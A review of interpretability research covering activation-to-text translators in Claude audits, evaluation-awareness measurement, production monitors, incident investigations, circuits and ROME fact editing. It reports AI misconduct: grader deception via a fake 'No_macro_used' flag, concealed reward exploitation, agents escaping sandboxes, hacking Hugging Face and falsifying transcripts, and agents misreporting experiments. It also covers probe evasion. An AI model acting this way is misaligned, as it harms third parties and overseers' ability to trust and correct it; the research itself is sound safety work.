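Readers can check the verbalizer's claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is planning or suspects. Because the verbalizer is a capable language model, it might infer something plausible from an activation that the original model never inferred. A linear probe has much less capacity to add such inferences. The researchers therefore trust broad themes over details, give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and look for confirmation by other methods.

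One such method is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector:

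Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original)

Adding Δ to the activation at the line break made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. This is evidence that the model was using a plan for the rhyme and that the description captured it. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were strange.

### What the audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language of the eventual answer well before the model used it and almost never named other foreign languages.

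The model seemed to have learned to guess a user's native language from very weak clues, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. They later found such examples. An engineer might have guessed the cause without an NLA, since a reply in the wrong language already suggests mixed-language data. Still, this is the most useful result of the audit because it led to training data that people could check and correct.

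In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, which could look like trying to deceive the user about the tool. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch without planning to hide it. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, supported the claim that the model already had an answer, because they showed it drawing more on that answer than on the tool's.

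In a more worrying case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a training task that prohibited them and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Its written output gave no reason for this, but the NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied similar behaviour in Opus 4.6 with a simpler task. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit contained no word that the model could repeat. But the original behaviour depended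 on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Measuring awareness that the model does not mention

As with Sonnet 4.5, the audits also examined whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, this time looking for suspicions it did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each response and used the NLA to describe the activation at each one. Another model graded the descriptions, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

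Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives several of the rates, and the paper adds the figure for internal coding sessions.

| Source of the transcripts | Transcripts with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% |
| Conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

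In the test for destructive actions, the model never said it suspected anything. The claude.ai conversations came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The 4% for internal coding sessions is two of 50 transcripts, and both were about designing evaluations.

The researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise level. Some noise is inevitable because a transcript counts as aware if the grader flags even one of its 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, about 5% of harmless transcripts would count as aware. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion.

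No one can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether measured awareness moved in the expected direction when they changed the model's activations or its prompts. They made a steering vector from the difference in activations between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't. They scaled the vector to a tenth of the typical length of an activation in the middle of the model and added it at every layer. On six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the measured rate and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise.

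These checks make it likely that the NLA detects something related to evaluation awareness, but they don't show that 26% is the true rate for SWE-bench. Some descriptions named that benchmark, and a model can recognise a familiar type of problem without suspecting a safety test. The NLA can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model voiced suspicions more often than the NLA detected them, apparently because the 50 tokens sampled were a small part of a very long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

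Simpler methods might also work. An auditor could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, but the model might lie or notice clues it had missed the first time. A linear probe would avoid both problems, and the researchers acknowledge that it might also detect unspoken awareness. The evidence therefore doesn't show that this measurement needed an NLA.

### Auditing agents with and without NLAs

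Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same kind of hidden objective as the model in the March 2025 auditing game. This version exploited 47 of 52 supposed errors in reward models and concealed this. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors. Finding odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, was not enough.

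Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without them won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found an NLA description that called this a known bias of reward models. SAEs revealed individual habits but not the idea that connected them, and they did not reliably improve the results. The NLA had trained only on general text, so it wasn't retrieving the incriminating documents.

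An agent with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. If each run independently had a 12% chance of success, 20 runs would include at least one success 92% of the time, but someone would then have to work out which of the 20 reports were right.

The researchers also had an advantage that a real auditor would lack. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about specific biases but never about the broader concept.

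An auditor with the right training data may not need NLAs. When agents could search only the original pretraining text, they often found the incriminating documents almost immediately, and NLAs didn't improve their results. When they could search all the training data, they tended to look in the wrong part of it, and NLAs did help. NLAs are therefore most useful to an auditor who lacks the data or doesn't know where to look in it.

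### Text-based monitors in production

By December 2026, Anthropic was using activation-to-text tools outside audits. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the tools form the basis of monitors that the company runs in production, which puts the tools at the deployed level. Lindsey also says that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

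The limitations of the May version help explain that caution. An NLA invents details, and it generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered longer transcripts impractical to cover in full and ruled out reading every token during a large training run. Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute; for Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 NVIDIA H100 processors. A production monitor presumably reads selected tokens or uses a translator that needs less compute.

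Activation oracles are one alternative. They also read activations, but they answer a specific question, such as whether the model is aware that it is being tested, which suits a monitor with a fixed list of concerns. However, their answers are sensitive to wording, and simple rephrasing changed the scores of Anthropic's versions by up to 10%. They also confidently invent answers, which the question can suggest, so an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to the question "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

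Translations may omit some dangerous information. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger in words, even though a simpler tool could detect it in the activations. Tools that read activations can also be attacked. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although the attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

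These weaknesses matter less if the translator supplements other monitors, as probes do in the cascades that detect misuse. The translator can catch misbehavior when the model's written reasoning looks innocent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so such cases may become more common.

### Investigating incidents at Anthropic

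Several AI agents attacked real computer systems during tests in 2026, and developers had to explain why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

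A second assessment, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. The assessment reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

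In both investigations, it matters whether the model believed its targets were real. A model that attacks a stranger's server while believing the server is part of an exercise has a different fault from one that knows it isn't and attacks anyway. Lindsey says such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and gives these two as examples of work in which the interpretability team has invested significantly. Lindsey's account is enough to rate the use of interpretability in incident investigations as occasional, but it is weaker evidence that activations changed the conclusions.

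Text search found the incidents. For the September assessment, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Translating activations on that scale would take far too much compute, so tools like NLAs are useful only once a search has picked out a few transcripts.

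### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a more serious incident in July 2026, when agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

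According to Henry, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. These records were not entirely trustworthy. The agents expected a scorer to check the transcripts, so they had looked for ways to fake, alter or erase them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones.

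Activations would have provided evidence not written by the agents themselves. But developers don't normally store activations, so an investigator has to run the transcript through the model again to get them. Henry quotes METR as saying that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI described the model as unavailable to its own researchers too. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none.

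Even with access, internal evidence might not have resolved much. Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length, and this case closely fits that description. A simpler safeguard was also missing. OpenAI reported that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning was not running at the time, and that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

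## Circuits reverse-engineered from language models

A circuit describes the steps that lead from a model's input to its output, whereas a probe or a translated activation describes what the model represents at one point in its computation. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers worked out three circuits in small networks in unusual detail. The results became some of the best known in the field, but no engineering tool has come directly from any of them.

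### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in December 2021, in models with two attention layers and no MLPs. An induction head continues a repeated pattern, and it relies on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and each word is one token:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the one after it. The vector for "sat" now includes the fact that "cat" came before it.
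2. At the second "cat", the induction head produces a query that matches the keys of tokens that followed "cat".
3. The key of "sat" matches, so the head puts most of its attention there.
4. The head copies "sat" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

In the pattern "A B … A", "cat" is A and "sat" is B. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the model doesn't need to have memorised the pair in training. A one-layer model can't do this, because the induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

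*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it. The paper measured this ability as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. For example, losses of 2.6 and 3.0 give a score of −0.4.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Early on, every model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had only correlations, and they called their overall case circumstantial.

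Later ablations support the claim in somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial prediction task without their induction heads. A 3-billion-parameter model's performance also dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

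### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) also found induction heads within a larger circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They studied sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The model scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two scores, or logits, was 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

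The researchers invented path patching to find the heads responsible. They ran the model on the sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, but only along one route, such as the direct route to the final scores. If the logit difference fell, that route had carried information needed for the task.

Wang and colleagues first found the attention heads that directly affected the output, then the heads that affected where those heads attended, and so on back towards the input. The circuit has 26 heads of seven types.

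| Head type | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals its position |
| Induction | Sends the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Passes the signal to the last token, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
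| Name mover | Attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

In one further test of these roles, the researchers calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

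They also tested the circuit as a whole. If *F* is the average logit difference, *M* the full model and *C* the circuit with every other head's output replaced by an average, then

faithfulness gap = |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| = 0.46

This is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. A stricter test, completeness, removes the same set of heads *K* from both:

completeness gap = |*F*(*M* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

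If the circuit includes everything the model uses, this gap should be small for every *K*. It was small for random sets, but a search for the worst cases found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

The model's redundancy makes such gaps hard to avoid. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. Someone who tests a component by removing it could wrongly conclude that it does nothing. A good faithfulness score doesn't rule out missing components either, since a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well.

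### Modular addition

The most complete explanation is of a network that does arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12.

The network turns each number into an angle. With *p* possible numbers and a whole number *k*, it represents *a* by the cosine and sine of *ωa*, where *ω* = 2π*k*/*p*. It then combines the two inputs using the identities

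cos(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*ωa*) cos(*ωb*) − sin(*ωa*) sin(*ωb*)

sin(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*ωa*) cos(*ωb*) + cos(*ωa*) sin(*ωb*)

On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The angle-addition identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which correspond to 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

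To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* the score

cos(*ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*ωc*) + sin(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*ωc*)

The score is highest when *c* is the right answer. Here the right answer, 2, scores 1, but 1 and 3 each score 0.87. To widen the gap, the network adds up the scores for several values of *k*. With *k* = 1 and *k* = 5 together, 2 scores 2 and no other number scores more than 1.

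Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts getting new ones right. They measured the trigonometric circuit during training and found that it grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers.

A measure like this could in principle show developers that a model is about to gain an ability, but only if they already knew the algorithm. The algorithm can vary even for this task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that networks can instead learn a method nicknamed "pizza", or several methods at once. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms, the mathematics behind these angles, elegant but specific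 to modular addition.

### Automated circuit discovery

Finding circuits by hand takes a lot of work, and in 2023 researchers automated part of it with a method called ACDC. ACDC represents the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges are the flows of information between them. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, cutting the edges that aren't needed for the task (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026).

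To test an edge, ACDC replaces the information it carries with information from another prompt. It usually measures the effect with the KL divergence between the original probabilities *p* and the new ones *q*:

KL = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*)

Suppose the model originally gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. If patching one edge changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. If patching another changes them to 0.89 and 0.11, the divergence is about 0.0005. With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC would keep the first edge and delete the second.

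*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that ACDC recovered most of a circuit that people had already found. Researchers still have to choose the behaviour, write the prompts and work out what the remaining components do.

### Circuits on other prompts

A circuit's description may apply only to the kind of prompt its discoverers used. Wang and colleagues tested theirs by adding a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift of a bottle of milk. Because the circuit works by avoiding repeated names, they expected the addition to cause errors. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%.

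This prediction was correct, and it was the closest the circuit came to practical use. But the researchers acknowledged that someone could have found the weakness without the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their description of the circuit didn't cover.

Labels for individual heads can fail in the same way. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head in Pythia-160M, another small model. On 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

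Méloux and colleagues include causal analyses in their warning about networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to try to trace computations in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

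The researchers first built a replacement model, which substitutes 30 million features for the neurons in Haiku's MLPs. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what the MLPs output. For each prompt, they copied Haiku's attention patterns and added error terms to make up the difference between the two models. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the strength of a connection from feature *s* to target *t* as

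*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the activation of *s* and *w* its effective weight on *t*. A feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The researchers then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the path through Texas, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated California features instead. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

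The researchers got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only a small part of the computation. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they could show a name mover head copying "Mary" but not explain why it attended to "Mary" instead of "John". Explaining that is the main achievement of the indirect-object circuit analysis.

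### Practical uses of circuits

Induction heads are the circuit most likely to have influenced engineering, through the design of alternatives to the transformer. A transformer can look back at any earlier token. A model such as Mamba compresses what it has read into a running state, so it has to store "A B" before there is any sign that "A" will return. Engineers can check whether a new design has lost the ability to recall "B" when "A" returns by asking a small model to continue repeated random sequences, which takes little compute.

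*Mamba* (Albert Gu and Tri Dao, 2023) reports that its designers drew on intuition from artificial tasks, including selective copying and induction heads, to design the model's selection mechanism, which lets it keep or discard information depending on the input. This supports the claim that induction heads influenced Mamba, but the paper describes using the induction heads task, which tests only behaviour. An engineer can check whether a model completes "A B … A" without knowing that a transformer uses two heads to do it. The research on circuits did give designers a reason to care about the result, by linking this simple skill to in-context learning in general.

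The main users of the indirect-object circuit are other interpretability researchers, who test their methods on it. ACDC's developers did so in 2023, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) used the same task in GPT-2 small, partly because its answers are easy to score and the circuit is already known. Both this circuit and modular addition remain at the demonstrated level.

Engineers occasionally use attribution graphs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes their use in a case where a calculation tool was rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Features related to deception had made the investigators suspect that the model meant to mislead the user. The graph showed that a feature for "ends in 91", from the model's own earlier calculation, outweighed one for "ends in 92", from the tool's result.

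The graph changed the explanation of how the false report arose, but it didn't rule out deception. Features for deception became active just after the model gave its answer, and an activation oracle described the reply as deceptive. Anthropic's account of the case mentions no resulting change to the model or its training.

Other uses in 2026 are experimental. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures by Qwen3 models on tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following, and built detailed attribution graphs for 23 of them. The graphs had some regular patterns, but their structure didn't separate the failures into clear types. An engineer with thousands of failures would need such types to decide what to fix first.

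### From an explanation to a tool

Researchers choose narrow tasks because they are easier to explain, but engineers rarely need help with them. GPT-2 small completed almost all the indirect-object sentences correctly, so there was little to fix. The explanation may not carry over to other models. When Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the names.

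Labour is another obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can usually understand an attribution graph within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. At 90 minutes each, reading the graphs for 1,000 prompts would take one person about nine months of full-time work.

Incomplete coverage matters most in safety work, where an auditor wants to know that a model has no hidden fault. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss important computations, so finding no fault is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

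Even a complete and correct circuit may not change anyone's decision. Engineers learned which tokens to keep in the cache from the discovery of attention sinks, and the refusal direction gave people a specific thing to remove. A description of 26 heads doesn't suggest a similar change. If a model confuses names, its developer can train it on more examples without knowing which heads cause the error. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the field was still far from most of its engineering goals, and the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since shifted away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

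### Using AI agents to study circuits

AI agents could do much of the work of reverse-engineering circuits. Cammarata proposes using them to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale people couldn't manage.

Haklay and colleagues tested a more limited version of the idea. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to explain what each one did. The agent proposed hypotheses, tested them and revised them, using an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Its explanations were competitive with the published ones but usually didn't match them perfectly. The doubt about the previous-token head in Pythia-160M also came from the agent's experiments, so agents can correct human work.

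The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent didn't have to find the circuits and Opus 4.1 appeared to have memorised the published findings for at least one task. The same model did about as well as the agent when it was given a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one attempt. Newer models would probably do better, but they may also have been trained on more of the published answers.

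Checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they had not. Haklay and colleagues propose an automatic check that swaps components. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should have little effect on the model. Descriptions of single neurons are easier to check, because researchers can test them on new passages, as Tigges and colleagues did.

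Automated reading of attribution graphs is at an earlier stage. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a pipeline that groups features by how they respond to varied prompts, and reports results on two circuits about capital cities. Such a tool would be most useful to investigators who already have a specific question, such as whether a model's false report was deliberate, and can't have an expert spend hours reading each graph.

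## Locating and editing facts in model weights

A circuit description rarely shows an engineer what to change, but research on stored facts seemed likely to. If a model stores a fact such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in a few weights, an engineer who finds those weights could update the fact without retraining the model. In 2022, researchers reported finding such weights and editing them so that a language model wrote as if the tower were in Rome. The edit takes a few seconds, and the researchers released their code and a benchmark. Many papers have since built on the method, but there is no good evidence that anyone uses it in a product.

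### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal states that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, relies on to recall a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the researchers save every activation.
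2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". The model usually gives a wrong answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The indirect effect of the restored activation is

IE = *P*(answer, corrupted with one state restored) − *P*(answer, corrupted)

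If the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 90% to 1% and restoring one activation raises it to 41%, the indirect effect is 40 percentage points. That activation therefore carries much of the information the model uses to predict "Seattle".

Over 1,000 factual sentences, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs. Restoring their outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The MLP results came from restoring about ten neighbouring layers at once, so they locate the effect only to within a range of layers.

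Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up a subject's properties at the end of its name, and that attention later carries the relevant property to the end of the sentence.

### How ROME moves the Eiffel Tower

To test this idea, the researchers tried to change a fact by editing one MLP. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's second matrix, *W*, as a store of key-value pairs. The key *k* is the list of neuron activations that the subject produces, and the value *Wk* is what the layer then adds to the residual stream.

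ROME first finds the key for the Eiffel Tower by averaging the neuron activations at the end of the name over about 50 short texts. It then uses gradient descent to find a value *v* that makes the model answer "Rome" when asked for the tower's location. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The last step replaces *W* with

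*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

*v* − *Wk* is the difference between the output the layer should give and its current output. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that ordinary text produces and is used to limit the edit's effect on them. The update is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

In a two-dimensional example, the value (1, 0) means "Paris" and (0, 1) means "Rome". The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8). If *W* has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), it maps both keys to (1, 0), which means "Paris". To edit the Eiffel Tower's location to "Rome", the gap between the new value and the current one is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).

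Because the two keys overlap by 0.6, an update without *C* would also change the Louvre's value to (0.4, 0.6), which is closer to Rome than to Paris. Calculating *C* from these two keys makes *C*⁻¹*k* equal to (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to the Louvre's key. The new matrix has the rows (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75). It returns (0, 1) for the Eiffel Tower and still returns (1, 0) for the Louvre. A real layer handles many more subjects than its keys have dimensions, so it can't separate them all this cleanly.

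### Early results and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. It tests whether an edit also works when the statement is rephrased and whether it leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL. MEND is an earlier method that trains a second network to propose weight changes.

| Method | Edited statement | Rephrased statement | Similar subjects unaffected |
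|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. The test is lenient, though, because an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else. Meng, Bau and colleagues give more striking demonstrations on the project's website, where an edited model treats the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome when prompted about travel from Berlin, and suggests nearby sights in Rome.

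ROME changes one fact at a time, and its accuracy began to fall at 32 edits. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. For one layer, the update is

Δ = *RK*ᵀ(*C*₀ + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of *K* are the new keys, the columns of *R* are the gaps between desired and current outputs, and *C*₀ represents the existing associations. This formula balances the new facts against the old ones, whereas ROME forces an exact match for its one new fact.

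After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEMIT scored 98.9% on the edited statements and 88.6% on rephrased ones. ROME, applied 10,000 times, scored about 50% on both. MEMIT took 7.4 hours, or less than three seconds per fact. Meng and colleagues asked whether methods based on interpretability might become "a commonplace alternative" to fine-tuning.

### Whether tracing finds the right place to edit

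The ROME paper gave some evidence that tracing identifies good places to edit. On average, edits generalised best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where tracing had also found large effects. But these averages could match even if tracing didn't identify good places to edit individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared tracing effects with editing success fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one at several layers.

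If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at layers where a fact has a large traced effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in ROME's success each factor explained:

| Information used to predict success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
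| Traced effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME left little variation for tracing to predict, because its average score was above 96% at every tested layer but the last. Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and other tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

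An edit can succeed far from where the model normally retrieves the fact, probably because every layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough change in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute.

Tracing still contributed to ROME's design by drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where edits work better than at other tokens. But people who use ROME can skip the tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, ran ROME at the default layer in EasyEdit, a library of editing methods.

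### Related facts that don't change

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested what else changes after the Eiffel Tower edit. The model used the new location only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When the prompt started from Rome instead, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and it still put the tower in Paris when prompted about that city. This is because ROME's formula changes the output for one key, and a prompt that doesn't name the tower never produces that key.

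In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that depend on it. If Lionel Messi changes teams, for example, the league he plays in may change too. Their benchmark contains thousands of edits, each with questions about related facts. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand. On GPT-2, the editing method ROME gave the right answer to 26.5% of questions that followed logically from the edit and to about 38% of those that combined it with another fact.

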